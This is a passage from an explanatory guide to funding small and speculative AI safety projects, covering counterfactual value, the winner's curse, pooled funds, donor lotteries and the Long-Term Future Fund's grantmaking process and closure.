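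A small request can also deserve more time if the project might grow. Stein-Perlman calculates that finding a project ten times as good as the funding bar, and moving $1 million to it from one that only meets the bar, creates $9 million of surplus value. If the better project is only 1.5 times as good as the bar, the surplus is $500,000. A grantmaker with a reasonable chance of spotting the next MATS in a pile of $25,000 requests should therefore read the pile, though it isn't obvious that spending ten hours on each request would help.

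### How money and gaps can exist together

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, objected to Muehlhauser's advertisement. He asked why good organisations were still short of money if money was going unspent because Coefficient had too few grantmakers. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which test or study AI systems; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI.

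Alexander also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time recommenders who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if part-time recommenders can't do the job well, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient was desperate for staff and these organisations still lacked money.

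Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient rates well might still have a gap:

1. It wants a wider mix of funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
2. It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
3. It became able to use more money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
4. It is in the queue for a renewal or expansion, and staff won't reach it soon.

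Lack of staff time explains small gaps much better than the $10 million gaps Alexander had in mind. A grantmaker who normally gives out $17,000 an hour could spend about 600 hours on a $10 million grant before falling below that rate, but only about six hours on a $100,000 top-up. A well-known organisation that could use $10 million well should therefore be among the first to be considered. If it isn't, Coefficient probably doubts that the next $10 million would achieve much, or the organisation doesn't want that much of its budget to come from one funder.

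Neither of those explanations has much to do with a shortage of grantmakers, but they can be reconciled with one. Muehlhauser said most of the new staff time on his team would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which means choosing a gap first and then finding a founder to fill it. This takes far more hours per dollar than answering applications, which he believed was nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund did. Coefficient had closed a call for proposals to free staff for this work. On this view, the money is idle because the projects it would fund don't exist yet, and Coefficient expects them to be a better use of it than giving METR another $10 million.

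That answer is coherent, but it depends on new organisations achieving more than proven ones would by expanding. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with the approach so far but gave no figures. He guessed that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants filled gaps of the four kinds above, and said he had information that made him less keen on some of the recipients. His comments don't settle whether the fund's quick judgements are worse on average.

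The reply's main weakness for an outside donor is that it didn't say which reason applied to which organisation. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund this. If a group needs a wider mix of funders, only other donors can fill its gap. A group in the queue may just need enough money to last until Coefficient gets to it. A group below Coefficient's bar has a gap only according to someone with a lower bar or a different opinion of its work. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all five of Alexander's examples, most of them within the past year.

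Others doubted that grantmakers were scarce. One commenter divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, or fewer than three organisations of ten. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that the count should cover everyone who could work in the field if somebody paid them. That number is more useful to a funder trying to enlarge the field, but nobody knows what it is.

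An earlier comment by Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at what was then Open Philanthropy, is harder to reconcile with the idea of a large stock of neglected work. He agreed that a staff shortage had held back his area. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. However, a foundation can only count the projects its search finds. Coefficient later admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical funding, and said it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been active in the meantime.

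The shortage may also have changed since May. Coefficient now approves grants faster, and Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page in mid-October. Coefficient may have hired the people it wanted, or it may have too few managers to hire more, since Muehlhauser said existing managers could take on only so many junior staff.

### Displacement and waiting

Displacement occurs when one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same project. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), illustrated the problem with two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she has a reason to give nothing and spend her money elsewhere. Bob is in the same position, so each does best by keeping quiet and waiting, and meanwhile the charity has no money. Lightcone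 Commons contrasts donors, among whom "everyone wants to be last", with business investors, who want to be first because early shares are cheap.

GiveWell thought that SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, should raise $6.3 million. A donor wanted SCI to have more and privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million. If GiveWell had counted that gift towards its target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same as without the gift. If the donor had said nothing and given at the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two, so the gift raised SCI's income by $500,000 and displaced $500,000 of other donations.

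Displacement can also happen a year late. A large donor may promise to pay a fixed share of a charity's gap, say half, so that small donors know their gifts will add to the total. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that when gaps carry over from one year to the next, an extra $10,000 from a small donor this year makes next year's gap $10,000 smaller, and the large donor then gives $5,000 less.

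Sometimes a gift leads another funder to give more. Coefficient says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures, so $1 from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about $1 more. This works only if the organisation is already at its limit and Coefficient wants to give more. A donor can check by asking how much Coefficient money the organisation has had to turn down.

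A donor can avoid displacing other funders by waiting until they have all refused. Stein-Perlman calls this generally uncooperative, because it leaves other people to pay for things the donor also wants. It is also slow, and a new project may lose its founder while donors wait for each other.

### A formula for counterfactual value

A donor can combine these considerations in one line:

**Counterfactual value = p × W + (1 − p) × F**

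Here *p* is the chance that the work would otherwise go unfunded, *W* is the value of the work, and *F* is the value of whatever another funder would do with the money this grant saves them. *W* and *F* are easiest to measure in dollars at the donor's own funding bar. A $20,000 grant is then worth making if the answer is above $20,000. The figures below are invented.

| | Obscure $20,000 project | $20,000 for a popular organisation |
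|---|---|---|
| Value of the work (W) | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance it would otherwise go unfunded (p) | 80% | 5% |
| Value of the other funder's freed money (F) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Counterfactual value** | **$52,000** | **$24,000** |

The popular organisation does better work, but the obscure project is the better grant by a wide margin. It would still be the better grant if its chance of going unfunded were only 15%. The result is more sensitive to the quality of the work. If the obscure project were worth $20,000 instead of $60,000, the popular organisation would be the better grant.

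For the popular organisation, *W* has to be the value of the next $20,000. Donors can easily mistake this for the average value of all its work, which is usually higher.

*F* is the number donors most often forget. If the other funder's next-best grant does only half as much good, the gift to the popular organisation is worth $14,500 and the donor should have kept looking. Coefficient said in 2025 that it could typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. If that is right, and an outside donor pays for one of those grants when Good Ventures would have paid anyway, the donor loses between half and four-fifths of the grant's value. Coefficient was looking for new donors when it published the figure, and its own spending has grown a lot since.

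The formula changes slightly for projects in a queue, because the choice is between money now and money later. Suppose another funder will certainly pay for the obscure project in six months, and the delay would cut its value from $60,000 to $45,000. A grant today gains $15,000 by avoiding the delay and frees money worth $20,000 elsewhere, for a total of $35,000. That is less than the $52,000 in the table but well above the cost.

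The formula leaves out the time saved by a quick approval. Zhang found that evaluating the best applications had less direct effect than expected, because another grantmaker would probably have approved them. But approving them quickly saves the applicant from applying again and the other grantmaker from evaluating the application. Zhang thought these savings made up for most of the lost effect.

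The calculation can also mislead when several donors use it at once. If two donors are each 95% sure that the other will fund a project, both will calculate a low value for their own grant and neither will pay. A donor whose estimate is low because they expect one particular funder to pay should ask that funder whether it will.

### The winner's curse

When other funders turn a project down, a donor's money is more likely to determine whether it goes ahead, but the project is also more likely to be poor. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Stein-Perlman applies the idea to grants. A donor makes the difference only where nobody else wanted to pay, and the other funders may have known of a problem with the project.

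Suppose 30% of projects like the obscure one are good, and that a good project is worth $200,000 and a poor one nothing. This gives the average of $60,000 used above. Suppose a careful funder refuses 90% of the poor projects and 40% of the good ones. The table shows how the value of the same $20,000 grant changes as the donor learns more.

| What the donor learns | Chance that the project is good | Chance it would otherwise go unfunded | Counterfactual value |
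|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has assessed it | 30% | 80% | $52,000 |
| One funder assessed it and refused | 16% | 90% | $31,000 |
| Two funders assessed it separately and refused | 8% | 95% | $16,000 |
| Two funders refused because of their own rules | 30% | 95% | $58,000 |

After two refusals, this grant can be the best or the worst in the table, depending on the reasons for them. Those two results differ by $42,000, so a private donor whose time costs $1,250 an hour should nearly always call to ask about the reasons.

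Stein-Perlman also recommends checking with grantmakers or experts who might know more. He warns that this won't always work, because some of what they know is secret or would take too long to explain. Muehlhauser, for example, said he had specific information behind his doubts about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, but did not say what it was. Stein-Perlman says that many of his views come from reasoning rather than experience, but the argument for checking with others doesn't depend on having made many grants.

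Refusals are often less independent than the table implies. Funders in this field know one another and ask the same people for references, so a second refusal may only reflect the same opinions as the first. Coefficient is also the main or only funder in some of its areas, as *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) points out. In those areas, a refusal from Coefficient can end a project that nobody else has looked at.

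Calling other funders can make this worse, because if every donor phones the same well-connected grantmaker, they all repeat that person's mistakes. Asking for facts is safer than asking for a verdict. If an applicant took a previous grant and never delivered the work, that is a reason to say no. Hearing that a grantmaker "wasn't excited" tells the donor very little, particularly if the project is unusual.

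## Choosing between giving directly and giving through others

Checking whether a gap is real takes time and contacts that many donors don't have. They can let someone else choose the projects, but they give up some control. A donor who wants to fund small, speculative grants can give directly, pay into a pooled fund, back a regrantor or join a platform such as Lightcone Commons. Until recently, they could also enter a donor lottery, in which many people pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it all goes.

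The hours in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Minimum | Donor's hours | Fee | Speed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | None | 3 to 40 per grant | None, unless a fiscal sponsor takes a share | Days, once the donor has decided | Full |
| Pooled fund, such as the Transformative AI Fund | None | Under 1 | Ask the fund | No published target | Choice of fund only |
| Regrantor, through Manifund | Above $50,000 a year to sponsor a new one | 1 to 5 | Ask Manifund | Depends on the regrantor | Choice of person |
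| Joint platform, such as Lightcone Commons | $100,000 a year in total giving, at launch | A few to follow an evaluator, many more to judge projects | 5% on top | About two months planned for the first round | Choice of evaluators, projects or both |
| Donor lottery | Small: one person entered the first with $100 | Under 1 to enter, 40 or more for the winner | None in the first lottery | Weeks until the draw, then as long as the winner takes | None for losers, nearly full for the winner |

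Donors with over $100,000 to give can also use Longview Philanthropy's private funds. Longview sends reports on these funds only to those donors, which it says lets it back riskier or confidential projects. This suggests that publishing every grant makes a fund more cautious.

### The case for a fund

EA Funds thinks most individual donors will achieve more through a fund such as its Transformative AI Fund than by choosing projects themselves. Its best argument is that people with new ideas apply to funds, while a private donor mostly hears about organisations with a communications team and a wide network. It says that what a donor can find most easily is "disproportionately what least needs a marginal dollar".

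Fund managers also compare many applications and follow what becomes of them, so they learn what usually goes wrong with a type of project and can warn the next applicant. A fund spreads the work of checks, payments and reports over many grants. Ten hours on a $25,000 grant comes to 24 minutes per $1,000, while a private donor who spends ten hours on a $2,000 gift spends five hours per $1,000.

Pooling also helps small donors fund larger grants. A researcher who needs $30,000 to take six months off work usually can't start with $2,000, and a donor with $2,000 can't easily find 14 others who want to fund the same researcher.

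EA Funds makes one exception for well-informed and well-connected donors, some of whom may find better opportunities than a fund would. It doesn't say how donors can tell whether they qualify, and many probably think they do. A reasonable test is whether the donor can already name someone whose work they know well, who needs money, and whom the funds haven't heard of or have misjudged. A donor who would have to search the internet for a project is better off giving through a fund.

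These arguments are stronger for funds in general than for the Transformative AI Fund. Its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, but the new fund has a new team. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, and Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, advises him. EA Funds asks donors to judge the new fund by its quarterly reports and has promised the first by the end of 2026, so donors who are in no hurry can wait for it.

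A pooled fund may make no small, speculative grants. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five AI grants from the charity's fund for global catastrophic risks. They ranged from $63,000 to $500,000, and only two were below $150,000. One of those two paid for polling and press work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that has advised senior officials for years. These may be excellent grants, but a donor who gave to the fund hoping to support someone's first six months of research would have paid for other work instead.

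### Who checks the funds

Few donors can assess a fund any better than a project. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, has tried to help by assessing the groups that evaluate projects. Its Risks and Resilience Fund passes donations to funds that its researchers trust.

A recommendation of this kind rests on less work than donors might expect. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) assessed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to the public. Giving What We Can's researchers had about ten working days for each organisation, including planning and meetings. They could read the full reasoning behind only some of the grants, and saw only one case in which Longview had thoroughly considered a project and not funded it. Giving What We Can had also started the fund and written its publicity.

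Townsend found Longview's process sound, but warned that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. It was also likely that other donors would have paid for many of the fund's projects anyway. He found no clear reason to prefer either this fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, and Giving What We Can split its money equally between them.

By August 2026 both were closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that its researchers could not apply their old assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to a successor with a different team and scope. Of the eight possible evaluators they approached, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can hoped to have results by December. None seem to have appeared by the 5th, and the results would not cover AI safety anyway.

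The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have some grants to examine. Until then, Giving What We Can lists it as a promising option but doesn't recommend it, and treats the Founders Pledge fund the same way.

Money given to the Risks and Resilience Fund now may go unspent for months. Part of any donation received since October will probably go to the nuclear fund, if that is approved, and the rest will stay in the bank until the 2027 evaluations are finished. The researchers would rather wait than make a less informed decision now. That is reasonable for donors who trust nobody else, but it suits donors much less if they think the next year matters most.

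Longview Philanthropy closed its public Emerging Challenges Fund because running it took sustained attention, and the organisation thinks it is better at advising major donors. In 2025, Longview received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each, and directed more than $50 million overall. On the fund's page, Longview now suggests the Risks and Resilience Fund to former donors, but notes that it hasn't evaluated that fund in depth and that the fund has given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund in the past.

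### What a direct donor can do better

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the best places to give are those where the donor has local knowledge, so donors should start there. A donor who knows that a project lacks money only because nobody else has heard of it has little to fear from the winner's curse.

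In the earlier example, an obscure $20,000 project with a 30% chance of being good had a counterfactual value of $52,000. If a donor has worked with the applicant and correctly puts the chance at 50%, the value would be $84,000. But people also overrate their friends. If the true chance is 20%, the value is $36,000, and the donor would have done better funding an average stranger's project. Mowshowitz doesn't compare results to show which happens more often.

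Giving directly used to have a clearer advantage in speed. A private donor can still send money the same day, but BlueDot and the GTR fund now work in weeks rather than months, and few projects fail because of a wait that short. Private money is more useful when an applicant is stuck between rounds that take months, or hasn't heard back from the Transformative AI Fund, which has warned of slower replies while its team settles in.

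Private donors can also support work that would embarrass an institution. When a foundation makes a controversial grant, the criticism can affect its staff and all its other grantees, while an individual risks much less. Private donors can also give to advocacy groups that lobby freely, which many funds can't easily do. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that donors should move money to these groups from well-funded research charities, even though they would lose their tax deductions.

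Mowshowitz especially favors unconditional grants to individuals. He writes full-time because anonymous donors support him without trying to direct his work, and he believes that constant fundraising makes people choose projects that are easy to explain. Institutions find unconditional grants hard to justify to their own donors. A private donor can reasonably give one to someone who has already done good work, but giving one based only on a good impression is very risky.

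The remaining advantage is that a new donor can make a grantee less dependent on its main funder. This takes more money than small donors usually have. Suppose an organisation with a $2 million budget gets 60% of it from one foundation. To cut that share to half, other donors would have to add $400,000, which is 200 gifts of $2,000 or eight of $50,000. A new project funded by a single $150,000 grant is easier to help, because one gift of $50,000 would reduce its main funder's share to 75%. Even then, the grantee becomes much more independent only if the new donor would keep giving after the main funder left.

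### How a donor lottery works

Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a pool, and a random draw picks one of them to allocate the whole $100,000. Each person has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, so on average each still directs $1,000. But the draw saves research time. If all 100 people each spent ten hours choosing a charity, they would use 1,000 hours in total. With the draw, the winner can spend 100 hours, ten times as long as any of them would have spent alone, and the other 99 don't need to do the research.

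Research is also worth more per hour when the donation is larger. If it makes a donation 20% more effective, ten hours spent on a $1,000 gift add $200 of value, or $20 an hour, while a hundred hours spent on $100,000 add $20,000, or $200 an hour. The winner can also fund things that $1,000 could not, such as a new organisation's entire first grant.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, held the first donor lottery among effective altruists in January 2017. According to *Donor lottery details*, he set aside $45,650 in his donor-advised fund, dropped a planned 1% fee, and spent three or four hours arranging the lottery. Giving What We Can later ran lotteries using random numbers that the US standards agency publishes, so that nobody could rig the draw.

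The main objection to donor lotteries is that a random draw is a strange way to choose a grantmaker. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025), in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, argues that fund managers get their jobs because they are good at evaluating grants, and that they gain experience each year, while a lottery picks a new amateur each time. The author thought a random winner would probably need about 500 hours to beat a manager at EA Funds, for a grant of perhaps $100,000 to $200,000.

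If the winner's time is worth $50 an hour, 500 hours of research cost $25,000. A winner with $200,000 would have to do 12.5% more good than the fund to justify that time. Forty hours would cost $2,000, so the winner would need to do only 1% better, but the author would be surprised if so little research were enough.

Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, replied that the lottery doesn't depend on winners being brilliant. Someone who would give ten times as much to the same charities can take a 10% chance of having ten times the money. The expected good is the same, and they do the work of choosing only if they win. A winner who can't choose better than a fund can donate to it.

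That reply works in principle, but it assumes that winners judge their own ability well. AnonymousEAForumAccount knew of no evidence that winners gave to funds when they should have, and the last winner to publish an account of their choices had won in the 2018–2019 lottery. Comments on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* suggest that a recent winner may feel pressure to do something original. One commenter noted that past winners had chosen only one to four recipients each, and worried that the losers would stop thinking about where to give.

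Another commenter thought lotteries were one of the best ways to give, but said that anyone with an unusual idea that probably wouldn't get money otherwise should evaluate it and fund it directly. This exception covers many small speculative grants. If a friend needs $1,000 for computing this month, a 1% chance of allocating $100,000 next month doesn't help.

No public donor lottery seems to be running at the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) counts 16 lotteries since 2018, with total winnings of $4.7 million. The last took place in January 2025. Giving What We Can reported that 21 donors put in $108,577.65 for a chance to direct $200,000, and a backer covered the rest. The donors had a combined 54% chance of winning, and one of them won.

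The charity stopped running lotteries to focus on its pledge. It offered its software to any organisation that would take them over, and held early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism, but no successor is apparent. A group of friends could still run a lottery themselves, as Christiano did. They would need someone trustworthy with a donor-advised fund, and the winner could then support only registered charities, which rules out direct grants to most individuals.

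### What public guides can and can't do

A donor who wants to choose directly can use other people's research. *GiveWell for AI safety* lists several public sources, some of which assess individual organisations and some of which give only criteria. Mowshowitz's yearly guide is one of the most detailed. For each organisation, the 2025 edition gives its purpose, its leader, Mowshowitz's confidence in it and roughly how much more money it could use.

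Mowshowitz says he had too little time to investigate every promising applicant seriously, so a low confidence rating in his guide may only mean that he didn't get around to checking. He leaves out organisations that he considers poor uses of extra money, along with some that asked not to appear, so readers can't tell why one is missing. He discloses that the first organisation on the list is his own and that he has long-standing ties to Lightcone Infrastructure, the one he rates highest.

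A highly rated organisation may not need more money. Mowshowitz had high confidence in the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, but wrote that it needed no money at the time. He also gave low priority to training programmes because he expected others to fund them. Donors who copied his list without reading his reasons would also give those programmes low priority.

Guides go out of date quickly. The *Donation guide* (2025), last updated that June, recommended donor lotteries two months after Giving What We Can had announced the end of its own. Mowshowitz planned a new edition for 2026, but anyone still using the 2025 edition is relying on research at least a year old.

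For small speculative grants, the biggest problem with guides is that they mostly cover organisations, so they won't list someone with a six-month research plan and no employer. A project also becomes less neglected once it appears on a popular list. Guides are more useful for learning how an experienced person reasons. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) sets out one donor's priorities alongside what its author calls shallow reviews, so a reader who disagrees with the priorities can ignore the choices that follow from them.

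### Three donors

If a donor gives $2,000 a year and their time is worth $50 an hour, ten hours of research cost $500, so their choice has to be 25% better than a fund's to make up for it. An hour spent reading a fund's latest report costs only 2.5% of the gift. This donor should usually pick a fund or a regrantor and do no further research.

Giving directly makes more sense when the donor knows the recipient well, because they have already learned most of what they would otherwise need to research. BlueDot's early grants averaged $650, so $2,000 would pay the computing costs of about three small projects. But BlueDot would probably have paid for them itself, so the donor should first ask whether the recipient has applied there. The donor could also save for several years or join a private lottery, in which 25 people contribute $2,000 each and one of them, chosen at random, allocates the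 $50,000.

A donor with $50,000 a year can afford to look for projects. Forty hours of work at $50 an hour comes to $2,000, or 4% of the budget, which covers two first grants of $25,000 to pilot organisations. Whether this donor should give directly depends mostly on whom they know. In a comment on *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Manifund recommends its regranting programme to people who trust its regrantors but have no strong view about which organisations are best. Someone with good contacts in one area could make one direct grant there and give the other $25,000 to a regrantor or fund that covers the rest of the field.

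Donors who give directly should also expect few successes. At a 2% hit rate, a donor who makes 20 grants over ten years has a 67% chance of no hits. Giving through a fund raises the average result only if its managers choose better than the donor would, but it spreads the money over more projects and lets the donor learn from many more failures.

For a donor giving away $1 million a year, the constraint on giving directly is time. Forty grants of $25,000, at ten hours each, would take 400 hours, or about ten full-time weeks. Lightcone Commons would charge $50,000 on top of the $1 million to handle it, or $125 for each hour saved. Longview and Coefficient Giving would also accept a donor of this size. Few such donors need to choose a single route, and one who knows a neglected area well could keep $200,000 for direct grants there and delegate the rest.

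Gifts this large change what other funders do. A donation of $1 million would equal a quarter of what the Transformative AI Fund expects to give in 2026, so the donor has good reason to ask how the fund would use the money before giving it. The fund might hire another grantmaker, which could be more valuable than making more grants, or it might accept weaker applications. A gift of this size can also make a medium-sized organisation less dependent on its main funder.

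Acquaintances will also start pitching projects to a donor known to have $1 million a year to give. Mowshowitz thinks this can damage friendships and make it hard to get honest information. He says Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund in large part to avoid this problem. Because other people made the decisions, Tallinn could credibly tell anyone who asked him for money that the choice wasn't his.

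## Running a fund that anyone can apply to

A donor who is tired of pitches from acquaintances can send those acquaintances to an open fund, which takes applications from anyone and puts them through the same process. An open fund may also attract applicants whom no donor has met. Coefficient Giving's first open call for groups that encourage effective giving brought in 40 applications, several from new initiatives it hadn't known about. It funded 11.

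An open fund has to read every application that strangers send and reply before the applicants run out of money. The Long-Term Future Fund often struggled to do that.

### From the form to the payment

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictional grants that resembled real ones. One was $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety work. A real applicant would start by filling in a form.

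A short form saves everyone time but favours projects that are easy to explain. The Centre for Effective Altruism used one for its 2017 scheme and asked for more information when staff couldn't judge a proposal from the form. It is easy to forget the time that unsuccessful applicants spend. If 900 people each spend four hours applying and 270 get grants, they spend 3,600 hours in total, or about 13 for each grant. A one-hour form would save 2,700 of those hours.

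Next, the fund removes the applications that have no chance. The organisers of the grantmaking.ai round screened out 143 of 581, about a quarter. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that look AI-generated.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, the chair gave each application to one fund manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a spin-off that the managers announced in 2023, uses the same method. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the principal investigator writes an assessment and gives a score. Other managers can then read the application and the assessment before adding their own scores, so their scores are not independent of the principal investigator's.

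If the average score is high enough, people who know charity law check the grant. Almost all applications pass this check. The applicant then signs the paperwork and gets the money.

The last step is to tell the public what the fund paid for and why. The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish written explanations of its grants, but the chair stopped requiring them when managers could no longer keep up with applications. A searchable database replaced the reports, and the fund began to omit some grants at the recipient's request or for other privacy reasons. The chair hoped managers would still write about their grants voluntarily, but few did. The last full report covers May 2023 to March 2024.

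### Where applications got stuck

Until 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund worked in rounds, usually three a year. Its managers decided on grants in the April 2019 round through a mix of independent votes and discussion, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). A new chair, appointed in February 2021, let people apply at any time.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
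| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Acceptance rate | 16% | 30% |
| Total given | $1.3m | $9.1m |
| Average grant | $38,000 | $35,000 |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled while applications quadrupled. The fund had seven times as much money to give, and the quality of applications may also have changed, so the higher rate doesn't show that the fund became less careful.

The chair thought rolling applications had greatly increased the fund's impact, because other funders either had fixed deadlines or supported a narrower range of work. For example, a person whose job offer expired in March no longer had to wait for a round in June. But money and interest in AI safety boomed at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the figures how much of the growth came from dropping the deadlines.

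The managers had other jobs and generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week. They could set aside a few busy weeks when applications came in rounds, but with rolling applications, an average of 17 arrived each week, each with its own deadline. If six managers each worked five hours a week, they would have had 30 hours for those 17 applications, or about an hour and three-quarters each, including any calls to referees.

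If a fund receives even slightly more applications than its managers can assess, a long backlog builds up over time. If 17 applications arrive each week and managers finish 15, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 after a year, which is about seven weeks' work.

The fund's median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, while its mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time. For example, if nine out of ten applicants got an answer in exactly 29 days, the tenth would have to wait 279 days for the mean to be 54.

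Much of the work ended up with the chair, who assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked decisions. By 2023 most applications got a review from only one manager, plus a second opinion from the chair. Managers left often, and new ones needed more of the chair's help than experienced ones. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, each decision mattered more because other funding had disappeared, and at least one manager was busy with the aftermath. The fund eventually warned applicants on its form that it might miss their deadlines and that they should apply elsewhere too.

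The obvious remedy was to hire people, but the researchers best able to judge proposals were often doing the kind of work the fund wanted more of. The chair wasn't convinced that they should leave that work to read applications, and so wasn't very good at recruiting them. A former manager thought the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise, and give them more support. The former manager also disliked that the existing system moved money mostly within established social circles, with little supervision.

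### Setting a bar when income is uncertain

Caleb Parikh showed donors how the fund's bar, the lowest score it could afford to fund, depended on its income. He ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top until the money ran out. His colleague Linchuan Zhang then combined details from real applications into fictional ones to show what each extra sum would fund.

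| Money for six months | Bar | Example of a grant this money would add | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Above 2.9 | Four months for the physics PhD student | $7,500 |
| $5m | 2.5 | Translating a blog series about the importance of this century into Spanish | $15,000 |
| $7.5m | 2.0 | A year of theoretical research by a computer scientist whose last grant produced little | $85,000 |
| $10m | Lower than the fund had ever used | A trip to present an alignment paper that the managers didn't think very important | $2,000 |

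The fund wanted $5 million for the next six months but had only about $1 million in reserves and firm promises. It set the bar for grants at 2.9, between the levels that matched those two amounts. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023 and had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July, so it could have run out of money in a month. They also calculated that the higher bar introduced in late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year.

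A project that scored 2.6 would have received money in October 2022, when the bar was 2.0, and in June 2023, when it was 2.5. The fund would have refused the same project in August 2023 because the bar had risen again. The applicant might reasonably have concluded that the idea was bad.

Saving more in good years would make decisions more consistent. Suppose a fund receives $8 million one year and $2 million the next. If it spends everything as it arrives, it will accept weak projects in the first year and refuse much stronger ones in the second. Carrying over $3 million would let it fund the stronger projects instead.

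The Long-Term Future Fund evened out its spending over months but generally not over years. Its managers didn't consider themselves experts on when donors should spend. They also couldn't invest idle money as well as a large foundation could, and donors had complained about funds that were slow to pay out. The fund planned to look for more applicants and lower its bar for funding if donations rose, and to raise the bar or send applicants to other funders if donations fell.

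That policy makes sense if donors can save the money themselves, but small funds may now lose many donors at once. One person who answered Chen's question about a crash in AI companies' value thought the chance was probably more than 10%. A fund whose donors hold shares in those companies has good reason to keep more than a month's spending in reserve.

The scores were also rough. Managers mainly tried to judge whether a project would clear the current bar, so they scored obvious acceptances and rejections less carefully. This works while the bar stays the same. But after it moves from 2.0 to 2.9, a manager who gave a project 2.8 under the old bar may have had no reason to distinguish it from a 3.2.

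*The Grant Decision Boundary*, a later list from the Long-Term Future Fund, describes more projects near the fund's cutoff. One applicant wanted $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs. Another asked for $50,000 to spend a year building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia. The largest request was $175,000 for three years of PhD research on predicting how AI systems behave. Requests of such different sizes can fall near the same cutoff because the fund compared each project's value with its cost.

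The list doesn't show which projects the fund accepted. A commenter found this frustrating and asked whether some rejected applicants would have been funded if they had asked for 10–25% less. This is a good question for any fund, since an evaluator who finds a $60,000 project slightly too expensive can offer $48,000 instead of rejecting it.

### Why the fund closed

By 2026 the fund seemed to be limited more by time than by money. It publicly recorded $1.2 million of grants in 2025, compared with $5–6 million a year until 2024, though grants that it kept private may account for some of the drop. When it announced its closure in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left, enough for about three years of grants at the 2025 rate.

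Parikh explained that he and the other managers had more useful things to do. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had started Lightcone Commons. Parikh thought small grants needed someone's full attention, but he doubted full-time grantmakers would come to understand the field deeply enough to make much better grants. The fund had therefore relied on people who mostly did research or ran organisations, and who knew the field well but never had enough time to judge other people's work.

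Many of the grants Parikh most wanted to make created legal or reputational problems for the Centre for Effective Altruism and took up a disproportionate amount of time. He noticed that he had begun to avoid considering some kinds of project as a result.

Parikh's explanation partly conflicts with Coefficient Giving's claim that AI safety needs many more grantmakers. He doesn't think a shortage of time to evaluate grants is the main thing preventing donors from using billions of dollars well. He would rather the field got better at noticing and acting on important ideas that others have overlooked. But his own fund did run short of evaluation time, so applicants had to wait.

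The managers decided not to pass on the fund's name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. They assigned about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund.

### What the Transformative AI Fund changes

The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, instead of a group of part-time managers. Its scope is also narrower, because EA Funds wants it to concentrate on AI and will support work on biological or nuclear risks only where AI is involved. Most grants will still be below $150,000, and EA Funds doesn't expect any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future.

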